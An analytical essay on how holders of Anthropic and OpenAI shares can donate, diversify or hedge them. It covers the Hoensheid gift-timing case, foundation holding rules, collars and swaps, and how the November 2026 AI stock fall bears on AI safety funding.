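A donor avoids tax on the gain only if she gives the shares before their sale is practically certain. The U.S. Tax Court's *Estate of Scott M. Hoensheid v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023) describes a donor who waited too long. In April 2015, Hoensheid, a part-owner of a Michigan company, and his two brothers signed a non-binding letter of intent to sell the company to a private equity firm for $107 million. Hoensheid wanted to put about $3 million of his shares in a DAF at Fidelity Charitable before the sale, but he told his lawyer that he did not want to transfer them "until we are 99% sure we are closing".

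Fidelity Charitable received the share certificate on July 13. By then the company had paid staff $6.1 million in bonuses because of the coming sale, and Hoensheid had planned to distribute its remaining cash to himself and his brothers. The sale closed on July 15, and Fidelity Charitable received $2.94 million for its shares. Hoensheid and his wife reported no gain on the donated shares and claimed a deduction of $3.28 million.

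The court ruled that the couple owed tax on the gain. It found that the brothers were highly unlikely to have emptied the company of cash if there had been even a small risk of the sale failing. Only minor terms remained to be settled, and the brothers' final approval was a formality. Fidelity Charitable had no legal obligation to sell its shares, which helped the couple's case but not enough to win it.

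They also lost the whole deduction. Hoensheid got a quote for the appraisal from an accounting firm, but instead used the investment banker arranging the sale, who charged nothing extra. The banker did not regularly do paid appraisals. His report gave the wrong date for the gift and valued the shares at about $340,000 more than the charity received. According to the IRS, disallowing the deduction added $647,489 to the couple's tax bill, before any tax on the gain. The court imposed no penalty because the couple had reasonably relied on their lawyer's advice about the deadline.

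A tender offer can create the same problem. In *Ferguson v. Commissioner* (1997), the U.S. Tax Court held that donors owed tax on the gain in shares they gave to charities during an offer for a whole company. Holders of 52% of the shares had accepted the offer by August 31, 1988, and the donors made their gift on September 12, according to Missouri Southern State University's *Ferguson v. Commissioner*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the decision.

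Other donors have given shortly before a sale and avoided this tax. In a 2020 case, a company's finance chief gave shares to Fidelity Charitable, and the company bought them back soon after. The Tax Court ruled that he did not owe tax on the gain, because the company would not have bought the shares if he had not donated them. Mayer Brown's *Tax Train Wreck* (2022) describes a case involving a gift to a DAF shortly before a hotel was sold. The court found that the imminent sale did not by itself make the gift too late to avoid the tax, but the IRS won on other grounds.

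McGuireWoods' *Timing is critical for gift of appreciated stock to avoid capital gain* notes that the court in Hoensheid's case looked at the substance of the transactions and set no fixed deadline for giving shares before a sale. OpenAI staff would be safest giving before a tender offer opens, and at the latest before they agree to sell. The risk of being taxed on the gain is smaller for holders of unlocked Anthropic shares, because people selling on the stock market normally have no buyer arranged in advance. A holder could give shares to a DAF in the morning and the DAF could sell them that afternoon, provided the holder had not already placed a sell order or agreed a block sale with a bank.

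### Rules that push charities to sell

A private foundation and its insiders (including its main donors, their spouses and descendants, and its managers) may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit because of a gift normally has five years to reduce its holding, and the IRS can allow another five for unusually large gifts. After that, it owes a 10% tax on the excess, and 200% if it still fails to sell. Congress extended these rules to donor-advised funds in 2006.

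US limits on private foundations' business holdings should rarely force Anthropic donors to sell, because a foundation may keep up to 2% of a company however much the foundation's insiders own. Two percent of Anthropic's 13.4 billion outstanding shares is 268 million shares, worth about $32 billion at the December 3 close. An average co-founder's entire 80% pledge is 193 million shares, which is below that limit.

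If all seven co-founders put their pledged shares in one foundation, it would hold about 10% of the company, and the co-founders' own votes would also count towards the limit. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. But according to Anthropic's filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Voting stock is normally measured by its power to elect directors, so the special share might count as up to 25%. The foundation might then need to show that the trust controls the company in order to use the 35% limit.

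If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, its 26% stake would exceed the basic 20% limit, but it has filed its tax returns as a public charity.

A foundation also owes federal tax if it makes investments that jeopardize its charitable purpose. The tax is 10% of the amount invested, and managers who knowingly approve the investment can owe tax too. The rule covers investments the foundation makes, not shares a donor gives it. A foundation could therefore keep donated Anthropic stock but might owe the tax if it borrowed to buy more. Regulators look closely at options and short selling, which could discourage managers from using them even to protect a large holding.

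State law puts more pressure on charities to sell. Nearly every state, including California, has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which requires charities to diversify unless they reasonably decide that special circumstances make another approach better for their purposes. Within a reasonable time after receiving shares, they must decide whether to keep them. They may consider an asset's special value to their mission, and a donor can set different terms in the gift agreement.

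An AI safety foundation could cite mission hedging as a special circumstance. AI stocks have tracked AI progress only weakly, so this argument would be easier to defend if the foundation held a fifth of its assets in them than if it held nine tenths. The board should record its reasons, since a state attorney general could later question the decision.

DAF providers usually avoid the issue by selling quickly, and the U.S. Tax Court has noted that Fidelity Charitable has this policy. In an earlier case, the court suggested that a provider's duties might even require it to sell a small stake in a private company when a buyer appeared. The IRS did not develop that argument against Hoensheid. If courts accepted it, donors would have to give earlier, because a charity's obligation to sell makes the donor more likely to owe tax on the gain.

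A donor who wants the shares kept may therefore prefer a private foundation. However, foundations pay a 1.39% tax on investment income, including gains on donated shares, so selling the $1 million of nearly zero-cost stock would incur about $13,900 in tax. They must also pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. A foundation with $1 billion of Anthropic shares would need about $50 million a year for grants and related expenses, and would usually raise it by selling some of the shares.

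### Which promises bind the donor

A completed gift to a DAF is irrevocable. Fidelity Charitable told the Hoensheids in writing that their contribution "cannot be refunded" and that it had "exclusive legal control" of the shares. Two other donors, Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn, sued Fidelity Charitable over how quickly it sold their donated stock, and lost in 2021.

Preparing to give shares does not complete the gift. Hoensheid argued that he made the gift on June 11, when his brothers approved the transfer. But the share certificate stayed on his desk for about a month and then went to his own lawyer's office, so he could have changed his mind at any time. If a donor asks the company or her own broker to transfer the shares, the gift is complete when the company's books show the new owner. An Anthropic employee who has signed a pledge form but still owns the shares has therefore probably not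 made a gift for tax purposes, even if the pledge is binding.

The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's registration document describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders could also keep the pledges in full without funding any working charity for years because, as Sataua notes, gifts to private foundations and DAFs would count.

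A donor who gives shares but keeps the right to vote them may lose the tax deduction. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS denied a deduction to a donor who had kept the right to vote the stock he donated, because he had given away only part of his interest in it. Dario Amodei holds proxies to vote Anthropic shares owned by charities, which could raise this problem for his own gifts. But an employee whose donated shares are subject to the same proxies does not keep the votes.

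### Giving early or selling late

Because of tax, a donor who has already decided to give and wants to diversify does better to donate shares early than to sell them first. If she sells shares with a cost basis near zero at $121 and pays 37.1% tax, she has about $76 a share left for charity. If she keeps the shares and donates them a year later, charity receives more unless the price has fallen below $76, which at 70% volatility happens in about one year in four. If she gives unlocked shares to a donor-advised fund (DAF) now and the DAF sells them at once, charity gets the full $121 a share and no longer depends on Anthropic's share price.

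A donor who is unsure how much to give may keep her shares, because she would owe tax if she sold them and could not take them back if she gave them away. If she still owns them when she dies, their cost for tax purposes generally resets to their value at that date, and nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain. Her estate can also leave any amount to charity free of federal estate tax. These rules give her a reason to wait decades, even if AI safety charities need the money within a few years.

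The deduction limit rises with income, so the year of a large sale is a good time to give. If the engineer with a $500,000 salary also sells shares for a $2 million gain in 2027, her limit for that year rises from $150,000 to $750,000. She could then deduct her whole $1.21 million gift by 2031 instead of losing $310,000 of the deduction. Many Anthropic employees will be able to sell most of their shares for the first time in 2027, so they have a tax reason to fund their DAFs by December 31 of that year. Staff whose stock units became taxable pay at the listing may have had their highest income in 2026 instead. If the lockup stops them from giving until spring 2027, they can't deduct the gift from their 2026 income, because unused deductions carry forward but not back.

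## Ways to reduce exposure before or instead of selling

An Anthropic employee who must wait until spring to give her shares bears the risk that the price falls before then. Investors can reduce this kind of risk without selling in several ways, some of which also raise cash. Most of these tools suit wealthy people who want to postpone tax. A DAF pays no tax when it sells, so for charitable money the tools are useful mainly while shares are locked or when the holder wants to keep control of a company.

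### Selling on a fixed schedule

Under US securities Rule 10b5-1, a shareholder can fix the dates, prices and amounts of future sales while she has no important inside information about the company. Her broker carries out the plan even if she later learns some, and she has a defence against a charge of insider trading. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and other staff must wait 30.

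A plan to sell on a schedule costs little, but it reduces risk only as the sales happen. If a donor sells a twelfth of her shares each month, she receives roughly the average price over the year. If the stock's volatility is 70%, the volatility of that average is a little over 40%.

Before it listed, Anthropic considered making these plans compulsory for all staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. That would be very unusual. 董's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* reports that only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans. Anthropic tells its staff a great deal about the business, so many of them may know things that outside investors don't. Compulsory plans would let it keep sharing this information and spread out staff sales.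 The company had made no final decision in July.

Under a compulsory plan, donors could tell charities months ahead when to expect cash, but they couldn't speed up a sale if a charity ran short. An employee who wanted to sell on May 17, when the lockup ends for most holders, would have to adopt her plan by April 17. Companies often stop staff from adopting plans between the end of a quarter and the next earnings report, so her practical deadline might be late March.

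### Puts and collars

*US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that US exchanges began trading options on Anthropic stock on November 23. A shareholder can now buy a put, the right to sell at a fixed price. If the share price is $90, a one-year put at $70 costs about $13 a share, assuming 70% volatility and ignoring interest. The holder must pay this in cash. Renewing the put every year costs about 15% of the share's value each time, though she recovers some of that money in years when the share price falls sharply.

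A collar removes most of the cash cost. The holder buys the same put and also sells a call, which gives someone else the right to buy her share at $120. The call brings in about $16, slightly more than the put costs. Bank fees would probably use up the difference, so the table treats the collar as free.

| Share price after a year | Share alone | Share with the put | Share with the collar |
|---|---|---|---|
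| $40 | $40 | $57 | $70 |
| $90 | $90 | $77 | $90 |
| $150 | $150 | $137 | $120 |

If the three prices are equally likely, the share alone and the collared share are both worth $93 on average. On the logarithmic curve, though, the share alone does as much good as a guaranteed $81, and the collared share as much as a guaranteed $91. A fund with one million collared shares could also promise charities $70 million at the end of the year, whatever happened to the share price.

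In exchange for that protection, the donor gives up any gains above $120. Anthropic's stock passed $90 in late November and closed above $120 on December 3, so this collar could have reached its ceiling within days. A donor who thinks safety money is most useful when AI companies boom would give up the gains she wanted.

The listed options market may be too small for the largest holders. On November 24, investors had traded almost 500,000 Anthropic options contracts by noon, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Each co-founder still holds about 237 million shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). A standard contract covers 100 shares, so each would need about 2.4 million puts and as many calls to cover their whole holding.

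A holder that large would normally make a private contract with a bank. The bank would protect itself by selling borrowed Anthropic stock, at first about 0.7 shares for every share in this collar. If DAFs used the collar for all 800 million shares in the employees' pledges and the match, banks would sell around 570 million shares. A very large hedge can therefore push the price down much as a sale does.

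### Raising cash without a sale

In a prepaid forward contract, a bank pays the holder now for shares that she will deliver later. With the same $70 and $120 limits, the bank might pay $65 a share today. After a year:

- If the price is below $70, she delivers the whole share.
- If it is between $70 and $120, she delivers $70 worth of stock.
- If it is above $120, she delivers $70 worth plus all the gain beyond $120.

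At $150, she would therefore deliver $100 worth of stock and keep $50 worth. She has nearly the same protection as with the collar, plus cash she can grant immediately. The $5 difference between the payment and the $70 floor covers interest and the bank's fee.

The contract usually postpones tax until she delivers the shares, although courts have ruled that holders owed tax immediately when they also lent their shares to the bank. Once the shares are free to transfer, the contract makes little sense for those she has already decided to give, because a DAF could sell each one for its full $90 and owe no tax.

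An ordinary loan against shares also raises cash, but the borrower keeps all the risk of a fall and adds a debt. Suppose a lender advances 40% of the shares' value and demands more collateral if the debt exceeds 50% of it. A loan made at the price of Anthropic's first trade, $111.50, would have been $44.60 a share, and the lender could have demanded more collateral once the price fell below $89.20. MarketWatch reported that the stock closed at $88.30 the next day. A borrower with no other assets might have had to sell at that price.

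Exchange funds offer diversification instead of cash. Investors with large holdings in different companies put their shares into one fund, and each receives a stake in the whole. After seven years they can usually leave with a mix of stocks and still owe no tax on the original gain until they sell those stocks. These funds charge yearly fees, generally accept only wealthy investors, and typically keep at least 20% of their assets in things like property to meet tax rules. An exchange fund may refuse Anthropic stock, or may already hold a lot of other technology stocks.

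Seven years in an exchange fund is a long time for an AI safety donor. If there is a 10% chance each year that safety grants stop being useful, the chance that they are still useful after seven years is 48%. Exchange funds therefore suit money that a donor plans to keep or to give to a less urgent cause.

### Betting against AI stocks

An employee who can't sell her Anthropic shares might bet against other AI companies, either by shorting their stock or by buying put options on a fund that holds it. Her protection depends on how closely Anthropic's share price follows theirs. If she shorts one dollar of the earlier example's basket of AI stocks for each dollar of Anthropic stock she holds, the volatility of her combined position falls only from 70% to 57%.

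The bet could also bankrupt her. If the basket doubled while Anthropic's price stayed the same, she would owe as much as her shares were worth and couldn't sell the locked ones to pay. Buying puts instead would limit her loss to what she paid for them, but one-year puts with a strike price equal to the basket's current price would cost about 16% of the amount covered.

People outside the company can bet against Anthropic directly. Themes ETFs' *Options Now Available on ANUU, ANDD & ANSS* (2026) advertises two funds that do so, one of which aims for twice the opposite of the stock's return. Such funds normally reset their bets every day, which makes them poor long-term protection against a fall in a volatile stock. If the stock rises 10% and then falls back to its starting price, a fund that bets against it one for one loses 1.8%, and one that bets double loses 5.5%. If the stock had 70% volatility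 over a year and ended at its starting price, the funds would lose about 39% and 77% respectively, before fees and interest.

A charity that expects Anthropic money could buy put options, since the rules for staff don't apply to it. But protecting $600,000 of hoped-for grants against any fall in value over a year would cost about $160,000. Most charities would do better to keep that cash as a reserve.

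### Why staff often cannot hedge

While Anthropic was private, its rules blocked hedges as well as sales. Its board had to approve transfers of shares and of "any interest in Anthropic stock". That wording could cover a contract in which an employee kept a share but passed its gains and losses to someone else. As Axios noted, companies can hardly police such contracts if the parties keep them private. But an outsider who signed one might be unable to enforce it. Anthropic also reportedly banned loans secured by its shares.

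Since the listing, the lockup has probably taken over much of that role. Lockup agreements in US listings normally forbid puts, collars, swaps and share-backed loans as well as sales, because hedging would let insiders avoid the risk the lockup is meant to make them bear. Staff could in principle have hedged the 10% of their shares that were released from the lockup on the first day, but most large US companies forbid employees to short company stock or trade options on it, and many also ban collars and prepaid forwards.

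The options for reducing exposure depend heavily on Anthropic's insider-trading policy, which charities may soon be able to read. US companies must file these policies with their annual reports, and Anthropic's first is due in early 2027. Donors should check whether the policy bans all hedging or allows it with permission, whether it lets staff pledge shares as security for a loan, and whether it applies to DAFs that an employee advises.

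Employers are also restricting less conventional hedges. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to bar staff from betting on their own employer in prediction markets, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. An employee who bets against other AI companies also risks liability. In 2024 a jury held a biotechnology executive liable for using confidential news about his own company to trade a competitor's securities. Someone at Anthropic who knew about a coming chip order could face the same charge for trading Nvidia shares.

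Directors and officers have even less freedom. Federal law bars them from selling their company's stock short and requires them to report their trades, including options, within two business days. If Dario Amodei bought a collar, investors would learn of it almost immediately and might take it as a sign that he expected the price to fall.

Tax law generally treats a hedge as a sale if it removes nearly all of the holder's risk of loss and chance of gain, and she then owes tax on her gain immediately. A collar at $89 and $91 would probably count as a sale, but the $70 and $120 collar should not, because it leaves her exposed to a wide range of prices. Even if a put isn't treated as a sale, buying it on shares she has held for a year or less generally restarts the holding period when the put ends. She would then have to wait another year before she could donate the shares and deduct their full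 value.

### Swaps and trades between donors

Employees mostly couldn't use banks, but in theory they could have turned to other donors. Manifund (2025) proposed an equity swap between an Anthropic employee and an outside donor with cash. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), by Manifund's head, describes Manifund as a nonprofit funding platform and donor-advised fund that mostly funds AI safety projects.

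In the proposal's example, the employee gives Manifund $25,000 of stock, and Anthropic's three-for-one match brings the gift to $100,000. The outside donor gives Manifund $100,000 in cash. The employee then recommends an immediate $100,000 grant from the donor's cash to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In exchange, the donor can recommend grants from the stock after Anthropic lists. If the stock has risen fivefold by then, he can recommend $500,000 of grants.

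He would have done much better, because the example valued Anthropic at $60 billion and it listed at 25 times that figure. Even if new shares had halved each old share's part of the company, his $100,000 would have become $1.25 million. The employee would have given up that money to fund MATS in 2025. Manifund argued that she might still want to make the trade, because early grants can do more good and she may care about different causes by 2028.

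The swap moves risk from one donor to another, so it reduces the field's total exposure only if the outside donor would not otherwise have funded the field. It also doesn't always bring grants forward. If the donor in the example would have given his $100,000 to a safety charity in 2025 anyway, the field receives the same amount of cash that year, and the employee only chooses where it goes.

By April 2025 Manifund was reporting that Anthropic was not very interested and was pursuing a different DAF arrangement. The swap depended on Anthropic, which had to approve any transfer and provide the match. Many employees also expected the price to rise, so they had little reason to swap or sell their shares. Since November the outside donor has had less reason to take part, because he can buy Anthropic stock on the Nasdaq. He might still accept locked shares at a discount, if the lockup allowed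 it. OpenAI's staff could use a similar swap, but they would also need their company's permission.

Informal donation trades don't require transferring any shares. For example, a donor with cash could let an employee direct $100,000 of his giving today in return for her promise to let him direct some of hers after the lockup. The adviser who forecast Anthropic's growth in March thought such trades might help, but warned that they easily go wrong between people whose aims only partly overlap.

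In the swap, both gifts are complete at the start, so the donors rely mainly on Manifund to hold the shares and follow the outside donor's later recommendations. In an informal trade, the cash donor relies on the employee to keep her word. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that she will and a 90% chance that the money will still be useful, he should ask to direct about $139,000 next year in return for $100,000 today.

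They also have to agree on whether she owes him dollars or shares. She bears the risk of a fall in the share price if she owes a fixed sum, but he bears it if she owes a fixed number of shares. Either donor can cheat without breaking the agreement, for example by asking the other to fund a charity that he or she was going to support anyway. A binding contract would settle some of these questions, but it could endanger their tax deductions because each donor would be getting something in return for a gift.

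### Diversifying without giving up control

The choices differ most between holders who can simply sell and holders who also govern the company.

| Holder | While shares are locked or unlisted | Once the shares are free to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Commit to a gift, and give early if the rules allow | Give to a DAF, or sell on a schedule |
| DAF | Wait, or join a tender offer | Sell at once, with no tax |
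| Private foundation | Wait, or join a tender offer | Sell and pay 1.39% tax on the gain, or use a collar |
| OpenAI Foundation | Sell privately or through a tender offer | Sell in public offerings or on a schedule |

A DAF that can sell seldom needs a hedge. A private foundation might use a collar if its board wants to keep some AI stock as a mission hedge but needs to protect a minimum budget. It can't enter into a swap with the employee who funds it, because US law forbids most deals between a private foundation and its main donors.

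Anthropic's co-founders would lose little control by selling, because most of their votes come from their special share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects them to run Anthropic largely through that share, and thinks that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Yet they have sold very little. Novaknown reports that the seven co-founders were the only existing holders who sold stock in the offering, at about $280 million each, and that Dario Amodei sold 1.4% of his holding. The lockup, optimism about the price and fear of alarming investors explain these small sales better than a wish to keep control does.

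The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI and also appoints OpenAI's board. It could probably sell many of its shares and still choose the directors, unless OpenAI's charter or its agreements with state officials tie that power to a minimum holding. The power comes from special appointment rights, since a 26% stake could not elect a board by itself. Selling a tenth of its shares would reduce the foundation's stake from 26% to 23.4% and raise about $14 billion at the end-of-2025 valuation, over 300 times what it granted that year.

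A smaller stake would give the OpenAI Foundation less weight in votes of all shareholders, such as those on a merger, but it might make the foundation more independent. If the foundation's directors delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI lost 10% of its value, the foundation would lose about $14 billion with its current stake, but only $7 billion if it had sold half its shares. Anthropic went further. The shares its trust uses to elect directors have no economic rights, according to the company's registration document.

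Hedging would be a poor substitute for selling. OpenAI has no listed options, and a bank would charge the foundation heavily for a put option or refuse to sell one, because there are no listed OpenAI shares the bank could use to protect itself. The foundation could bet against other AI stocks, but it appoints OpenAI's board and would have access to secrets about the suppliers and rivals it was betting against.

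Selling after a listing would take time. US rules normally limit a controlling shareholder's ordinary market sales in any three months to 1% of the company's shares or one week's average trading volume, whichever is greater. At 1% a quarter, the foundation would need six and a half years to sell its whole stake. It could sell faster through registered public offerings.

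## Whether an AI market fall would come when safety money is needed

Many lab shares will take months or years to sell, so charities should expect some funders to still own them the next time AI stocks fall sharply. The damage will depend partly on how many funders lose money at once and why prices fell, because some causes would make safety work less urgent and others more urgent.

### Why five funders may be little safer than one

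If a charity's funders are equally large, the volatility of their combined wealth is:

combined volatility = one funder's volatility × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × correlation)

Here n is the number of funders, and every pair has the same correlation. The table shows the result for five funders, each with a wealth volatility of 60%. The last column gives the number of independent funders that would offer the same protection.

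| Correlation between funders | Combined volatility | Equivalent number of independent funders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 52% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 60% | 1 |

A charity gains more from one funder with no AI shares than from 15 extra funders who own them. With 20 funders who all own AI shares and a correlation of 0.7, the combined volatility is still 51%. If one of the original five moved its wealth into Treasury bills instead, the combined volatility would drop to 42%.

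The relative size of funders also matters. If one funder supplies 60% of a charity's income and four others supply 10% each, the combined volatility is 38% even when all five are independent. AI safety funding is similarly imbalanced because so much of it comes through Coefficient Giving.

A large fall would not necessarily leave AI safety with less money than it had before the boom. If Anthropic's stock fell 80% below its listing price, the employees' and co-founders' pledges, with the company match, would still be worth about $36 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $3.6 billion. Charities that had hired staff because they expected much more would be in the most trouble.

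### What else moves with AI valuations

Funders that don't own shares in AI labs may still lose money in an AI slump. Good Ventures' fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, and in 2024 the foundation still appeared to own some Meta stock. Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects this year, largely for AI. Cryptocurrency fortunes have also paid for safety work, and they often fall when technology stocks do.

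AI companies' own safety budgets could also shrink in a market fall. Labs pay their safety researchers from revenue and money raised from investors. If investors stop funding a lab, it may have to choose between training its next model and keeping researchers whose work brings in little revenue. Anthropic considers safety research commercially valuable, which gives its safety teams some protection. Labs' donations to outside groups are easier to cut. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but the company has no obligation to give that much again in a bad year.

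A fall in AI share prices would also lower some of the costs of safety work. Suppose a lab pays a researcher $300,000 in salary and $500,000 a year in shares. If the share price halves, her total pay drops by 31% to $550,000, so she gives up less by moving to a charity that offers $250,000. If labs cut their safety teams, more experienced people would also be looking for work. Renting chips should become cheaper if AI companies cancel projects and leave chips idle, which would help researchers, though investors who paid for the chips would lose out.

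These savings would replace only part of the lost income. Suppose a charity spends 60% of its budget on staff, 20% on computing and 20% on everything else. If staff costs fall by 10% and computing costs by half, the same work would cost 84% as much as before. A charity whose income halved could then afford about 60% of its previous work. This estimate assumes the savings come quickly, but charities rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

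### The November 2026 fall

AI stocks fell sharply on November 5, 2026. Nvidia lost 9.3%, its rival AMD lost 17.3%, and the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the fall to the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. Economic news that day was fairly good, so fear of a recession is an unlikely explanation.

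On November 20 the index lost another 5.3%, and Nvidia lost 14%. Investors feared slower data centre construction and tighter limits on chip exports, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Nvidia's shares had already been under pressure from a scandal that brought down its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Japan's and South Korea's main share indexes also fell more than 5%, so a funder could not have avoided the losses by buying shares there.

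The Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies, briefly entered a bear market that day, meaning a fall of at least 20% from a recent high. It closed 19.84% below its record (Lange, *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*, 2026). On November 25 it crossed the 20% threshold again and was down 4.7% on the day at its worst, but closed only 0.6% lower (中财网, *美国股市：逢低买盘助美股收窄跌幅 纳斯达克100指数短暂进入熊市*, 2026). The wider US market recovered similarly, with the S&P 500 closing down 0.3% after being down 3.2% (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026).

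AI only partly explains the November 25 fall. *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026) also mentions new inflation figures and proposed tariffs. A Bloomberg report carried in 凤凰网's *纳指100较纪录高点跌20%逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元市值蒸发，芯片股领跌* (2026) put the total loss in market value since early October at more than $8.5 trillion, with six chip companies responsible for over 60% of the Nasdaq 100's fall. According to the report, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were spending so much on AI that their cash flow had turned negative.

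By the end of November, the market had recovered much of the loss. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) reports a gain of about 7.2% for the year so far. The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite lost 3.8% over November.

Meta's shares fell earlier than most, dropping by 19%, from $777.59 on September 24 to $630.56 in late October (The Bull, *Meta Platforms Shares Fall Negative On Year*, 2026). The last part of that fall followed Meta's announcement that it planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock, largely to pay for AI. The price went as low as $583.80 on November 5 (Ryder, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Down 4% on Insider Selling*, 2026). It was back at $641.37 four days later (Lincoln, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Shares Up 5.1%*, 2026), then reached a new low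 for the month on November 20 (*Meta Platforms Aktie*, 2026). Meta stock offers little protection from an AI slump, but it does not follow the chipmakers every day. On November 25, for example, Meta rose 3.4% while Nvidia fell almost 4%.

Government bonds did better. Ten-year Treasury yields fell on both November 5 and November 20, and bond prices rise when yields fall. The November 20 drop, from 5.04% to 4.93%, would have raised the price of a ten-year bond by a little under 1%.

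### What Anthropic's first weeks can show

Anthropic's shares sometimes moved against the market. On November 23, when Nvidia's board brought Huang back, Nvidia rose 31% and the Nasdaq rose about 6%, but Anthropic fell 1.4%. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, notes that the biggest gainers that day included CoreWeave and Oracle, which sell computing power, whereas Anthropic rents it. Good news for Anthropic's suppliers may do little for Anthropic, or may even raise its costs.

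Anthropic's closing prices on its second, third and fourth days of trading suggest that its stock does not offer protection against a general fall in AI shares.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| November 20 | −5.3% | −8.5% |
| November 23 | about +6% | −1.4% |
| November 24 | about −1% | −6.5% |

The correlation between these two columns is about 0.99, even though Anthropic fell every day. Correlation compares each day's change with the stock's own average, and Anthropic fell least when the Nasdaq rose and most when the Nasdaq fell. Over the three days, Anthropic lost 16% and the Nasdaq lost less than 1%. A donor who had switched from Anthropic to a Nasdaq fund on the first evening would have avoided nearly all of the loss, despite the high correlation.

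The same donor would have regretted it a week later, because Anthropic rose 34% in the week to December 2, from $81.91 to $109.92, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026). Between November 24 and 30, Anthropic gained 30% and the Nasdaq 100 about 3%. CoreWeave and Nebius, another seller of computing power, rose 23% and 18% over the week to December 2, so other AI stocks shared part of the rally.

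Three days is far too few to estimate a correlation, and the whole record is not much better. Anthropic's shares had nine daily price changes between their first close and December 3. If those changes showed a correlation of 0.5 with the Nasdaq, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9. A full year of trading with the same measured correlation would narrow that range to about 0.4 to 0.6.

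Even a good estimate from daily prices might not show whether funders are still poorer a year or two after a fall, which is what matters to charities. November's fall was too short to test that. Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE, quoted by Inquisitr, counts 15 falls of at least 10% from a record high since 1983, only five of which became bear markets.

### If AI progress stalls

Some people expect AI shares to crash because the technology will disappoint. *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* argues that each tenfold increase in computing power brings less practical benefit than the last, that the next increase costs an unwieldy amount, and that companies are running out of training data. If so, advanced AI would arrive later and safety funding would become less urgent. Funders would have less money when the field needed it less, which is the outcome mission hedgers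 count on.

This fall could still be the hardest on charities. After a stall, a funder might decide that grants have a 50% chance of ceasing to help within 20 years, rather than within five. On the logarithmic curve, that change cuts the best yearly spending rate from 13% to about 3%. If the stall also halved the funder's $1 billion, its grants would fall from $130 million a year to less than $20 million. The cut would be sensible, but most of the funder's grantees would have to shrink or close.

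Advocates might also struggle. *What happens if we have another AI winter* warns that in an AI winter (a long loss of interest in AI), the public could dismiss people who had raised the alarm as having fallen for another bubble, which would make policy harder to change for some years. The essay also says that such a winter would probably not stop companies from working on general AI.

Nothing in the November reports suggests that investors sold because models had stopped improving. Customers do not seem disappointed either, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about three and a half times its revenue in all of 2025.

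### If the money dries up but progress continues

Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that prices can diverge from AI progress because nobody can invest directly in AI being important. Investors can buy only things loosely related to it, such as chips, data centres and particular companies, and any of these can be overpriced while AI advances quickly. Higher interest rates could also lower share prices without changing the technology.

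An AI market fall can leave many safety donors poorer while the danger remains, so each remaining dollar does more good. The November fall looked more like this than like a stall. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners, quoted by Inquisitr, attributed it to slower data centre construction, slower earnings growth and "reduced funding sources for AI-related projects".

Research can continue after share prices collapse, as it did after the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq Composite lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. American companies cut their research spending by only a few per cent in 2002, more people went online every year, and Google grew into a large business before it listed in 2004. Telecoms companies had laid far more cable than they needed, and the survivors could use it cheaply.

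AI may depend more on investors than the early internet did. A reader commenting on an essay by Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues that AI improves because computing power and the number of researchers both grow exponentially, and that both depend on growing investment. A crash would interrupt that growth. Suppose computing power for training grows fourfold each year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, so effective computing power grows twelvefold. If spending held steady after a crash instead of growing, better methods alone would still triple effective computing power every year, provided the researchers stayed. That is a little under half the previous rate of progress on a logarithmic scale.

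Anthropic could probably operate for some time without raising more money. It received about $117 billion, before fees, from its listing and the private sale. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to The Bull. At that rate, the new money would cover more than six years of computing. Anthropic presumably plans to spend much faster, but it has more choice about when to cut back than a rival that must raise money every year.

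### If regulation limits growth

Limits on data centres or chip exports could lower AI shares by making growth slower or more expensive. If the limits also delayed dangerous systems, safety researchers would have more time and would need money less urgently. But construction might instead move to countries with weaker rules, which would lower American share prices and do little for safety. The voters who worried investors in November supported limits on construction, which companies can meet without testing their models any more carefully.

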